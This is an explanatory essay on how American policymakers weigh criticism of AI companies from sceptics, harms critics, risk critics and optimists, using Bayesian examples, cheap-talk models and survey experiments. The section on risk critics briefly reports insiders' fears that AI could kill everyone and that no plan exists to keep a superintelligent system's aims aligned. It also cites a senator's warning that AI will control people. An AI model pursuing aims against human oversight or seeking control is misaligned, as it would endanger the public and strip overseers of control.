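# How policymakers receive criticism of AI companies from sceptics and from optimists

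## Who criticises AI companies, and what it means to be heard

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have widely different views of the technology. Some doubt that it works as advertised, some object to harm it already does, and some fear it will become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Others expect AI to do great good and object only to what a particular company is doing with it. All of them want to be heard by policymakers, the people in government who decide whether and how to regulate the industry. People disagree about how much policymakers respond to the criticism itself and how much to the person making it. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, home to most of the companies working on frontier AI. The term "frontier AI" covers the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them.

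### Four kinds of critic

A capability sceptic thinks that people overstate AI's abilities or prospects. The best-known example is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the subject of The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argued that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were still unreliable, that profits remained elusive and that the investment boom was beginning to fail. He also admitted that inflated valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

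Harms critics care about present damage, such as bias, surveillance, bad labour conditions and the concentration of corporate power. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru accused the heads of SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Anthropic of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent. She said they also lobby to regulate themselves so that existing liability law does not apply to them.

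Risk critics, whom opponents often call "doomers", think AI is becoming powerful enough to cause catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, publicly agreed. He estimated the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years and added that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system's aims in line with human ones. Both men are insiders, meaning current or former employees or executives of frontier AI companies. Insiders can belong to any of the four groups.

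Optimist critics expect large benefits from AI and generally favour its development, but object to particular company practices. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is one example. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls advanced AI a transformative technology with the potential for broad benefits, but faults many AI chief executives for assuming that superintelligence will remove every institutional obstacle to change. An earlier piece, *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), questioned a Google claim and urged independent evaluation.

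Journalists and commentators use "sceptic" for nearly all of these people. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) counted Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, among his party's most vocal AI "skeptics" because of his stand on children's safety, jobs and electricity costs, which are a harms critic's concerns. A few months later Hawley published an essay, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026), whose title puts him nearer to the risk critics, since a machine has to be very capable before it can control anyone. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, applied the label even more broadly. It listed Narayanan and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as valuable sceptics, though neither denies the technology's worth. Mitchell replied that she would rather think of herself as an AI scientist.

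Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, wants to keep the word "sceptic" narrow. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he complains that policymakers who attack AI over the electric grid or children's mental health are "critics, not skeptics", because they accept the industry's premise that an AI revolution is coming. He thinks the real danger is a financial crash caused by overestimating AI, and he reproaches Senator Bernie Sanders for meeting Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic who warns about AI's risks and whose latest book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Gebru considers the extinction warnings overblown and sees regulatory capture behind them, meaning that a regulated industry bends the rules to its own benefit.

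Policymakers hear from some critics that AI barely works and from others that it is about to take over the world. A critic can also be both sceptical of AI's capabilities and worried about its harms. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argues that AI is dangerous because it is too unreliable for the power people are giving it. He does not expect extinction, but he thinks catastrophe is a real prospect, through AI-generated pathogens or attacks on infrastructure, and he wants a pause. The linguist Emily Bender, who with Gebru and others coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models, combines capability scepticism with objections to present harms.

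Anyone measuring how "sceptics" fare in Washington has to specify which sceptics they mean. When Sanders met Yudkowsky, a critic who warns about AI risk got a hearing, but Scherer saw the meeting as a defeat for his own side.

### The policymakers and their sources of advice

Members of Congress hear outside views most visibly at committee hearings, where the chair has the most say over who testifies, but they also listen to voters. Neither route requires expertise in AI. Hawley's essay opens with a local government meeting in Festus, Missouri, where hundreds of residents filled a school gymnasium. Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026) reported that conversations with parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots spurred his view that Congress should regulate.

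Congressional staff read the submissions, take most of the meetings and draft the text, so a critic who persuades a staff member may never need to meet the senator. Staff also take shortcuts. According to Scherer, Senator Sanders's staff asked ChatGPT to analyse federal job descriptions, and its analysis was the key source for a Sanders report's warning that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years.

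Federal agencies take criticism more formally. When they propose a binding rule, they normally publish a draft and must consider written comments from anyone who sends them. Many also appoint advisory committees. Critics of AI companies have limited opportunities to comment on rules this way because the main federal body for AI has little power to make them. R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) explains that the Trump administration turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is in the Commerce Department, and that Congress has given agencies there few regulatory powers.

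The White House can act by executive order without holding a hearing, and personal access matters more there. David Sacks, an investor and podcaster, advises President Trump on AI. In September 2026, Trump called Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage, and spoke to the audience over the speaker. Few critics of the industry have similar access to the president.

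Critics can also take their case to state governments, where legislatures hold their own hearings and governors sign or veto bills, often after lobbying from every side. According to R Street, legislators introduced over 1,000 AI-related bills in the first four months of 2025, most of them in the states. Because of that volume, the industry and its allies have pressed for pre-emption, a federal law or policy that blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. Pre-emption would prevent the governments most willing to act on critics' concerns from doing so.

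The American mood has swung twice since 2023. R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, contrasts a Senate Judiciary hearing of May 2023, where senators and witnesses discussed licences for AI and a new regulator, with a Senate Commerce hearing two years later titled "Winning the AI Race". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for regulation at the first and called a requirement for prior approval "disastrous" at the second. By then Trump had repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI. The swing back began inside his own party. Nusca (2025), in *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*, reported that Hawley and the governors of Florida and Arkansas opposed the president's plan for pre-emption. In 2026 the administration ordered a voluntary review of new models 30 days before release, and American Compass noted that within hours senior officials heard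 Hawley give a fierce speech against the industry. In September 2026 Trump called warnings from inside the companies a hoax. That quarrel did not follow party lines. Barrett (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, found that the socialist senator and Trump's former strategist agreed that Washington was moving too slowly to rein AI in.

### Four stages of being heard

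A critic has access when a policymaker's office agrees to a meeting, invites testimony or accepts a paper. The next stage is attention, when the policymaker asks about the argument, repeats it or answers it. The critic is believed when the policymaker thinks the claim is true. The last stage is a changed decision, when a vote, an order, a veto or the wording of a bill differs from what it would have been without the critic.

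Different people and pressures control each stage, so success at one is a poor guide to success at the next. A committee chair can grant access in an afternoon. Attention depends on officials' time, which is scarce, and on how vivid the message is. Belief depends on evidence and trust. A decision needs votes, a place on the calendar and the defeat of opponents, and even a fully convinced senator may be unable to supply any of these.

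Marcus's experience shows the gap between a hearing and a vote. He testified in the Senate in 2023 and came away optimistic because the senators seemed to want to do something. Three and a half years later, he wrote that nothing substantial had been put to a vote. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal got further. They already believed in the danger and had a bill, but Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they were still pressing congressional leaders to let the chamber vote on it.

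Critics can also get attention without being believed. Hubinger's post drew more than 20 million views and helped to provoke a string of hostile messages from the president. Voters were more receptive than he was. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60 per cent of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

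Critics can even change a policymaker's decision without persuading them. In 2025 the Senate considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, and two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, negotiated a five-year compromise with exemptions. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that the compromise floundered after Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office. She may have found their view of AI convincing, or she may have seen that the deal would hurt her standing with her own side. Other Republican senators were also rebelling against the moratorium, so the order of events doesn't show how much the calls to her office achieved.

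### Rejecting the speaker and rejecting the argument

Source discounting means giving a claim less weight because of who makes it, regardless of the evidence offered. The dispute of September 2026 provided several examples. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Sacks has also attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), published by the left-wing partisan outlet Raw Story, described Republican lawmakers scoffing at the warnings as a money grab. Even if all these charges were true, they would not establish whether AI is dangerous.

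Trump mixed the two kinds of reply. When he said "hoax", he was accusing the speaker. He also objected on the merits, arguing that a slowdown would squander the American lead over China. Whether that objection is right depends on facts about China, not on who raises it.

Critics also judge one another by their motives. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) explains insiders' fear of extinction as a way of claiming the greatest possible importance for their own work. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, objects to attacks that "follow the money" behind AI warnings, then looks into the motives of the industry figures who amplify those attacks. The digital rights group Fight for the Future judges the warnings separately from the people who give them. Its statement, *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), says in effect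 that the executives are untrustworthy but right about the danger.

Policymakers are sometimes right to discount a source. A legislator who cannot inspect a model has reason to ask what the speaker stands to gain and how the speaker's earlier predictions turned out. Schneier on Security (2023) warned that lawmakers who miss the subtext of each faction's argument may also miss the consequences. It is harder to establish whether a policymaker discounts a critic more than the critic's record and interests justify.

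The best way to tell whether officials are responding to a criticism or to the critic is to keep the argument the same and change the speaker. If officials read the same paragraph under one of two names, assigned at random, and their responses differ by name, the name caused the difference. Outside an experiment, the closest comparison is between two critics who bring the same complaint to the same body. What later changes a policymaker's mind is also evidence. Better evidence should persuade someone who rejected a claim for lack of it, whereas someone who distrusted the critic will change their mind when a person they trust repeats the claim. The reasons politicians give in public are weaker evidence, because a technical objection can hide a personal dislike, and a politician who attacks a critic's motives may have already considered the argument and rejected it.

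A poor reception can also have an innocent explanation. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) argues that much of the American left ceded the debate by settling on the idea that chatbots are mere autocomplete. He thinks this idea was perhaps defensible in 2023 but no longer is. A legislator who stopped listening to Bender because the systems had improved would be judging her argument. Critics who were never invited to speak are a separate problem, because policymakers did not hear their argument and so could not have rejected it.

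### Two claims to test

Salvaggio (2025) argues from experience in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* that policymakers often dismiss sceptics because of who they are. In the policy conversations he has joined, people who doubt AI's abilities first apologise for sounding like sceptics, which seems to make them more credible, and using the wrong vocabulary marks a person as an outsider. This is one participant's testimony, and he names no official who turned anyone away. He also says that the existential risk movement has persuaded lawmakers far more than the sceptics have. If so, his claim fits capability sceptics much better than risk critics, and it needs to be tested separately for each group.

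The other claim is that policymakers take the same criticism more seriously when it comes from an optimist, someone who wants AI to succeed. The Algorithmic Bridge recommends a similar rule to its readers. It says that people who object to any future built on technological progress "can be easily ignored", while those who hope for such a future but question its execution are the most valuable check on the companies. Policymakers may not follow that rule. The events of September 2026 are some evidence against the claim, because the people Trump accused of spreading a hoax included company heads who promise more from AI than almost anyone.

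## Theory: how a listener weighs a critic whose leaning is known

A policymaker can have a good reason to take an optimist's criticism more seriously than a sceptic's, even without liking the optimist more. Someone who objects to nearly everything AI companies do would probably have objected to the latest product whatever it was like, so the objection reveals little about the product. An objection from someone who usually defends the companies is more informative, because that person probably had a specific reason to speak up. Probability theory makes this intuition exact, and economists have studied what a listener can learn from a speaker with a known leaning since the early 1980s.

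### A worked example

The likelihood ratio measures how much a criticism should change a listener's mind. It is the chance that the critic would object to a harmful move, divided by the chance that the same critic would object to a harmless one. A ratio of 1 means that the critic objects equally often either way, so the objection carries no information. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change:

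odds of harm after the criticism = odds of harm before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a company's latest move is harmful, which is odds of 3 to 7. (The numbers here are invented.) A sceptic criticises 95 per cent of harmful moves and 80 per cent of harmless ones, so the sceptic's criticism of this move should multiply those odds by about 1.2, raising the policymaker's estimate only to about 34 per cent. An optimist criticises 40 per cent of harmful moves and 5 per cent of harmless ones, so the same criticism from the optimist should multiply the original odds by 8, raising the estimate to about 77 per cent.

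Out of 1,000 such moves, 300 are harmful and 700 harmless. The sceptic criticises 285 of the harmful moves and 560 of the harmless ones, so only about a third of the sceptic's 845 criticisms are right. The optimist makes 155 criticisms, and 120 of them are right. But the optimist overlooks 180 harmful moves, while the sceptic overlooks 15. A policymaker who acted only when the optimist criticised a move would usually be right to act, but would miss most of the harmful moves.

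A critic's silence is also informative, and a sceptic's silence tells the policymaker more than an optimist's. The sceptic stays silent on only 5 per cent of harmful moves but 20 per cent of harmless ones, so the sceptic's silence should lower the estimated probability of harm from 30 to about 10 per cent. The optimist's silence lowers it only to about 21 per cent, because optimists are silent most of the time. A policymaker who stops listening to sceptics loses this useful evidence that a move is harmless. The evidence is useful only if the policymaker knows that the sceptic has examined the move.

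When both critics have looked at the same move and judged it independently, the policymaker can multiply their ratios. If the sceptic objects and the optimist says nothing, the estimate falls to about 24 per cent, so the policymaker can end up less worried than before anyone spoke.

The weight of a criticism depends on how well the critic tells harmful moves from harmless ones, and the critic's leaning is only a clue to that. An optimist who criticised one move in ten at random would surprise people each time and still have a ratio of 1. A sceptic who objected to 95 per cent of harmful moves but only 20 per cent of harmless ones would raise the estimate to 67 per cent. The content of the criticism also matters, because listeners expect a capability sceptic to call a chatbot unreliable, but not to warn that it has become good enough to help build a weapon.

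### Talk between people who want different things

The example takes each critic's habits as fixed. In practice, critics choose their words knowing that policymakers will discount them, and policymakers know this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model of this situation. A well-informed speaker sends a message to a listener, who then takes an action that affects them both. The speaker gives up nothing by sending the message and the listener cannot check it, so economists call it cheap talk.

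Invented numbers can illustrate the model. Suppose the harm from an AI product can be anything from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The policymaker wants the strictness of regulation to match the harm. A critic knows the harm but always wants regulation 10 points stricter. If the policymaker took exact figures at face value, a critic who knew the harm was 50 would report 60. The policymaker would learn to subtract 10, the critic would learn to add more, and exact figures would lose their meaning.

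The critic can still credibly make a vaguer statement, saying that the harm is either "low", meaning below 30, or "high", meaning above 30. The policymaker responds with the middle of the stated range, which is a strictness of 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A critic who knows that the harm is exactly 30 wants a strictness of 40, which is equally far from both responses. If the harm is below 30, the critic prefers the milder response, and if it is above 30, the stricter one, so the critic has no reason to lie. "Low" narrows the harm to a range of 30 points and "high" to a range of 70, so, as in the first example, the policymaker learns most from this critic when the critic plays the harm down.

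Crawford and Sobel showed that, in general, talk can convey more when the two sides' preferences are more alike. With a gap of 2 points instead of 10, the critic can credibly distinguish up to five grades of harm. With a gap of 25 points or more, the critic can't credibly convey anything about the harm. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the proof of one of Crawford and Sobel's theorems, but the theorem still holds.

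Shared aims give policymakers a reason to trust a critic even when the criticism is not surprising. A senator who wants the AI industry to grow can exchange more detailed information with a critic who also wants it to grow. Likewise, a senator who already wants strict rules can learn more from a harms critic. In this theory, the critic whose aims are closest to the policymaker's has the advantage, so optimists have a general advantage only if most policymakers are optimists too.

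Policymakers can also get stuck ignoring a critic. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that cheap talk always has a "babbling" outcome, in which the speaker's words bear no relation to the facts and the listener ignores them. A critic who expects to be ignored has no reason to choose words carefully, which gives the policymaker no reason to listen. This can happen even when the two want exactly the same thing.

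A strongly biased critic can still be useful. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) note that cheap talk about a single question works only if the expert's incentive to exaggerate is not too large. Sobel describes their finding that when there are several questions, a speaker can, under certain conditions, credibly rank things even if nobody would believe the speaker's rating of any one of them. A harms critic who calls every AI product dangerous may therefore still be worth asking which of two products is worse. The critic would like strict rules for both, but gains nothing by directing the policymaker to the milder problem first.

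### Choosing a biased adviser

So far the policymaker has had no choice about who speaks. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, asked which advisers a rational politician would choose, assuming only that the politician wants the best outcome and that all advice is imperfect. He showed that, under certain reasonable conditions, the politician should seek out sources that lean the politician's own way. Psychologists call this selective exposure and usually treat it as a failing. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy and explained that a leader can recognise trouble from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation in a way that is not possible with a neutral adviser's.

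Advice is useful only if it might change what the policymaker does. Suppose the policymaker in the first example is reluctant to regulate and will act only if the chance of harm exceeds 70 per cent. The sceptic's criticism brings the estimate to 34 per cent, and criticism from a neutral adviser who criticises 80 per cent of harmful moves and 20 per cent of harmless ones would bring it to 63 per cent. Neither is enough. Only the optimist's criticism, which brings the estimate to 77 per cent, would persuade this policymaker to act.

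A cautious policymaker might regulate whenever the chance of harm exceeds 20 per cent. Starting from an estimate of 30 per cent, this policymaker already plans to regulate, and more criticism makes no difference. The optimist's silence lowers the estimate to 21 per cent, still just above the threshold, while the sceptic's silence lowers it to 10 per cent, and the policymaker drops the plan. The cautious policymaker should therefore consult the sceptic rather than the optimist.

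Calvert's argument makes it harder to accuse officials of being closed-minded. White House officials who take their AI advice mainly from investors and company executives may be avoiding unwelcome news, or they may have decided that only a friend of the industry could change their minds. Their response when one of these advisers objects shows which is true. If they ignore the objection, they lose the benefit that justified choosing friendly advisers.

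A leader's choice of adviser also depends on who else is advising. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an adviser with similar politics, another who is better informed but more biased, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first dismiss the political ally, because the informed adviser will be more truthful without the ally there. If the bias grows further, the leader eventually replaces the informed adviser with the ally. Whom a politician consults is therefore weak evidence of what the politician thinks of them.

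### Surprising validators and statements against interest

A surprising validator is someone who persuades by supporting a claim that their known views would lead people to expect them to oppose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the phrase in *Breaking Up the Echo* (2012), a New York Times commentary on why balanced news often fails to bring divided audiences together. Sunstein recommends sources that the audience cannot easily dismiss, and adds that people most readily believe those they identify with or already largely agree with. A surprising validator is therefore persuasive both because the claim is unexpected from that speaker and because the audience trusts the speaker.

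Glaeser and Sunstein (2014), in *Does More Speech Correct Falsehoods?*, formalise this idea to explain why correcting a false belief sometimes strengthens it. In their main model, honest people can easily send true messages, people in trouble have the most to gain from false ones, and listeners disagree about which sort of person is speaking. For example, when an official forcefully denies a report of corruption, supporters believe the denial, while opponents take its force as a sign of guilt.

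The same thing could happen when an AI company assures Congress that a new model is safe. Two legislators might both start by putting the chance of danger at 30 per cent. One trusts the company and thinks it would give such an assurance for 90 per cent of safe models and 30 per cent of dangerous ones. The other thinks companies give more assurances when they have something to hide, and expects them for 60 per cent of safe models and 90 per cent of dangerous ones. If both apply Bayes' rule correctly, the assurance lowers the trusting legislator's estimate to about 13 per cent and raises the suspicious legislator's to about 39 per cent.

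In the model, a message cannot backfire like this if listeners think it probably came from an independent source. Glaeser and Sunstein therefore recommend surprising validators, such as a politician's longtime critic who calls the corruption charges baseless. Opponents then have little reason to suspect a cover-up. Glaeser and Sunstein make this recommendation only briefly, in their conclusion, and support it with a few earlier experiments on unlikely sources.

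A statement against interest is a claim that seems likely to lose the speaker money, status or allies. American courts apply a version of this idea in an exception to their rule against hearsay. If the original speaker is unavailable, they may admit a remark so damaging to that person that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The risk of loss discourages false claims more than true ones, which raises the likelihood ratio. An AI company employee whose pay depends on a product will rarely invent a defect in it, but may also keep quiet about many real ones.

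Theories of costly signalling explain when such a sacrifice should persuade. In the best-known case, which Sobel recounts, employers treat a degree as a sign of ability because able people find a degree easier to obtain. If a degree were equally easy for everyone, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it. A resignation over safety is similar. A researcher who believes the danger is real may think speaking freely is worth the lost salary, but one who doesn't would give up the salary for nothing. If the resignation also brings a book contract or a better job at a rival company, it is much weaker evidence of that belief.

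Criticism that surprises listeners often involves a sacrifice by the critic, but either can occur without the other. A pro-business economist with no money in AI can surprise people by criticising a company while risking little. An employee whose colleagues have known about their doubts for years can lose a career by speaking out without surprising any of them. Optimists usually surprise listeners when they criticise a company, but whether they are also speaking against their interest depends on who pays them and who their friends are.

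### Where the argument stops

All this reasoning concerns claims the listener cannot check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes the cheap-talk tradition from another in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose a critic gives a Senate office the exact prompts that made a chatbot encourage self-harm, and the staff can repeat the test. The chatbot's response does not depend on who supplied the prompts, so the office has no reason to care whether the critic is a sceptic or an optimist.

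The critic's leaning can still affect which evidence they show. Someone who has collected a thousand chatbot conversations may hand over only the worst ten, which would prove that the problem exists but not that it is common. The leaning also matters when nobody in an office can interpret a technical test, because the office then has to take the results on trust.

Companies also face pressure when evidence can be checked. Sobel explains that if speakers can prove how good their products are, the one with the best product will do so. The one with the next best will then want to stand apart from the rest, and so on, until listeners assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. By this reasoning, a policymaker should be suspicious of an AI company that won't publish its safety tests. This holds only if speaker and listener agree on what counts as better, and people often disagree about what makes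 an AI system safe. The policymaker also has to know that the company has results to publish.

Frequent criticism may reflect frequent wrongdoing. In the first example the sceptic criticised 845 moves out of 1,000, most of them harmless. A more discerning critic, who objected to 95 per cent of harmful moves and only 5 per cent of harmless ones, would also make about 845 criticisms if 883 of the 1,000 moves were harmful. This critic's likelihood ratio would be 19, compared with 1.2 for the sceptic. A policymaker can tell the two apart only by checking how many of their past criticisms were right. Dismissing people as sceptics because they always complain assumes that the companies usually behave well.

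The optimist's advantage also depends on what the listener believes about the optimist's motives, and opponents can change that belief. Suppose the optimist turns out to work for a rival company and criticises 25 per cent of harmless moves instead of 5. The likelihood ratio drops from 8 to 1.6, and the policymaker's estimate after a criticism is about 41 per cent instead of 77. Opponents can lower the estimate without proving that the optimist works for a rival. If the policymaker thinks there is an even chance of it, the estimate after a criticism is about 53 per cent.

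Opponents therefore have an incentive to reinterpret a critic's interests instead of answering the criticism. They can present an apparent sacrifice as marketing, as when people claim that safety warnings serve the companies. A careful listener would also take the accuser's leaning into account. Someone who opposes all AI regulation would probably question a critic's motives even if they were sound, so the accusation should carry little weight without evidence.

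The economists Chung and Harbaugh tested recommendations from biased experts and found that openness about an expert's incentives can improve communication but does not necessarily produce unbiased advice. Disclosure rules can help legislators judge how much to discount testimony from a witness funded by an AI company, but legislators still have to estimate how often someone with that funding would say the same thing if it were false.

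### Three explanations and their predictions

Policymakers might treat sceptics and optimists differently for at least three reasons. One is reasonable discounting, described above, in which the listener gives a claim the weight that the critic's habits and interests justify.

Partisan motivated reasoning is the tendency to believe what suits one's political side and to find fault with the rest. *Self Deception as the Root of Political Failure* offers one explanation, a model in which people want to feel good about the groups they have already joined, so they ignore information that would spoil the feeling, even when it takes no effort to get. A legislator who reasons this way sincerely believes the party's view of AI and may not notice that loyalty influences that belief.

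Policymakers can act from self-interest without holding any mistaken beliefs. Politicians who want to keep their seats, donors and allies may vote against acting on a criticism they privately accept, or vote to act on one they doubt. Reasonable discounting and motivated reasoning explain what policymakers believe, while self-interest mainly explains whom they agree to meet and what they finally decide.

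The three explanations predict different responses to the same events:

| Event | Reasonable discounting | Partisan motivated reasoning | Plain self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critic supplies evidence that officials can check | It counts equally, whoever supplies it | Officials accept it if it suits their party and hunt for flaws if it doesn't | Officials may accept it, but act only if acting pays |
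| A known friend of the industry, from the opposing party, criticises a company | Concern rises sharply | Concern hardly rises if the official's own party backs the company | Officials respond if the critic brings votes, money or publicity |
| A known sceptic examines a product and finds nothing wrong | Concern falls sharply | Concern falls only among officials whose party already favours the company | Officials use the finding if it helps them politically |
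| A critic's earlier warnings prove correct | The critic gains influence with both parties | The critic gains influence mainly with political allies | Little changes unless voters or donors notice |
| Voters turn against AI companies, with no new evidence about the companies | Beliefs stay the same | Beliefs stay the same unless the party changes its position | Votes and public statements change |

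Several of these patterns have more than one possible explanation. Both partisans and the rational politician in Calvert's model prefer like-minded advisers. Legislators who become more divided after hearing the same testimony may be reasoning from different levels of trust, as in Glaeser and Sunstein's model. In some studies of elections, negative information about a candidate strengthened voters' positive opinion of that candidate. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes circumstances in which a rational voter would react this way, although the reaction looks irrational. Glaeser and Sunstein concede that existing research does not cleanly distinguish their account from motivated reasoning.

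When a Republican optimist persuades Republican senators to regulate a company, the evidence is also ambiguous. The senators may have been impressed that an optimist would complain, trusted a fellow Republican, or welcomed the political cover. An optimist from the opposing party makes a better test, because surprise would make the senators more receptive while party loyalty would make them less so. Evidence that officials can inspect makes a better test still, because they have no good reason to treat it differently depending on who presents it.

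Even then, party loyalty can bias a legislator's conclusion. The legislator may apply Bayes' rule correctly but start from an absurd estimate of how often the other side's experts raise false alarms. Detecting this requires comparing the estimate with the critic's record, including how many earlier warnings came true and how many harmless products the critic left alone.

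## Experiments: does the source change the response?

Most experiments that vary the speaker have tested members of the public, who are easier to recruit than politicians, and have dealt with health care or climate change. Experiments on elected officials have usually varied the message and kept the speaker the same. A few since 2021 have dealt with AI.

### Corrections from an unexpected party

Opponents of President Obama's 2010 health care law warned that it would create "death panels" to decide whether gravely ill people should receive care. Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested who could best correct this false rumour. Two months after the law passed, he surveyed 1,701 American adults online. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one of four versions of a news story. The first only quoted opponents repeating the rumour. The second added a correction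 from the American Medical Association and AARP, an organisation for retired people. The other two repeated the second version and ended with either a Republican senator or a Democratic congressman dismissing the rumour. The two politicians used different words, but in a later check with 1,354 people, readers judged the statements equally strong.

The speaker made little difference in the whole sample. After the Republican's correction, 58 per cent rejected the rumour, compared with 57 per cent after the neutral correction and 54 per cent after the Democrat's. Berinsky focused on the 876 people who passed two attention tests, because a hasty reader could easily miss a quotation at the end of a story. He questioned 699 attentive readers again about a week later.

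| What attentive readers saw | Rejected the rumour at once | Rejected it a week later | Supported the law at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Rumour only | 46% | 43% | 42% |
| Rumour and neutral correction | 60% | 51% | 46% |
| The same, plus a Republican | 69% | 58% | 48% |
| The same, plus a Democrat | 60% | 53% | 37% |

The Republican's advantage of 9 percentage points fits the theory of surprising validators, but it is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Each version had only about 175 attentive readers, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The speaker had a clearer effect on support for the law, which was 11 points higher after the Republican's correction than after the Democrat's. If the speaker made no difference, a gap that large would appear less than 3 times in 100.

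Democrats also responded more to the Republican than to the Democrat, although these subgroups were small. Party loyalty alone would have had the opposite effect. Berinsky concludes that corrections are more credible when politicians speak against their personal and political interests. However, the Republican senator had helped draft the provision that started the rumour, so he was defending his own work as well as contradicting his party.

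A week later the differences between the versions were no longer statistically significant, and readers of the Republican's correction rejected the rumour about as often as people who had read nothing. In a second experiment, Berinsky had some people answer questions that made them reread the rumour. Among people who had seen no correction, 42 per cent of those who reread the rumour rejected it, compared with 54 per cent of those who did not reread it, a difference of borderline significance. Repeating an accusation may make it more believable, which is a problem for any critic whose defenders have to repeat the charge to answer it.

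Climate change is a similar case, because American politicians have divided over it by party. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, attributed corrections to different partisan sources in a survey experiment. According to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, Republicans persuaded readers of both parties more than any other source, including scientists. In *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018), Benegal and Scruggs suggested that Republicans were more persuasive because they rarely take such a position and may suffer politically for it. Their example was Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who lost his party's primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.

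If surprise can outweigh expertise, it can also mislead people. A Republican politician normally knows less about the climate than a climate scientist does, and a listener who finds the politician more convincing is relying on a clue about sincerity, even though sincere people can be wrong. A legislator who trusted an investor's complaint about a chatbot over an engineer's, because the investor's was less expected, would also be putting apparent sincerity ahead of expertise.

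Later research casts doubt on how general the effect is. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested corrections about COVID-19, climate change and vaccines. It compared ordinary corrections with ones that cited a scientific consensus, some of them endorsed by a politician. Corrections endorsed by the reader's own party worked no better than ordinary ones. Readers found corrections endorsed by the opposing party less credible, and these could even strengthen the false belief.

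That last result is hard to reconcile with Democrats believing a Republican on health care or the climate. Perhaps a speaker from the other party persuades people only when the speaker concedes something by agreeing with them. A Republican who tells Democrats that climate change is dangerous is making a concession, while a Democrat who tells Republicans the same thing is repeating the usual Democratic position. The choice of comparison also matters, because a correction can appear effective when compared with no correction but add nothing to a plain statement of the facts.

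Opponents can also weaken a credible message by presenting it as political. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* reports an experiment in which party identity limited how much a statement of scientific consensus influenced well-informed Republicans. Politicising the science was a bigger obstacle, undermining the statement among nearly all partisans. This supports the earlier argument that opponents gain by attacking a critic's motives, at least when the audience is the general public.

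### Politicians judging people who disagree with them

In *How Politicians Discount the Opinions of Constituents with Whom They Disagree*, Butler and Dynes (2015) asked American state legislators and municipal officials to evaluate a letter that seemed to come from a constituent. Half read a letter that supported their own position on an issue, and half read one that opposed it.

Officials who read an opposing letter were less likely to think that the writer understood the complexities of the issue or felt strongly about it, and more likely to suspect that the letter was a form letter from an interest group. Butler and Dynes found the same tendency whether or not the issue divided the parties.

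In this experiment, the officials' opinion of the speaker depended on what the speaker said. Source discounting is the reverse, but the two look the same to an observer. A senator who opposes AI regulation might call a harms critic ill-informed because of the critic's reputation, or because the critic wants regulation. In the second case, the senator would say the same of an optimist who wanted regulation.

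Some of this discounting could be reasonable, because a legislator who has studied an issue carefully has some grounds for thinking that people who disagree have missed something. But that doesn't explain why officials thought their opponents cared less, since people can be both mistaken and passionate. The suspicion of form letters also resembles the September 2026 charge that warnings about AI were part of an orchestrated campaign.

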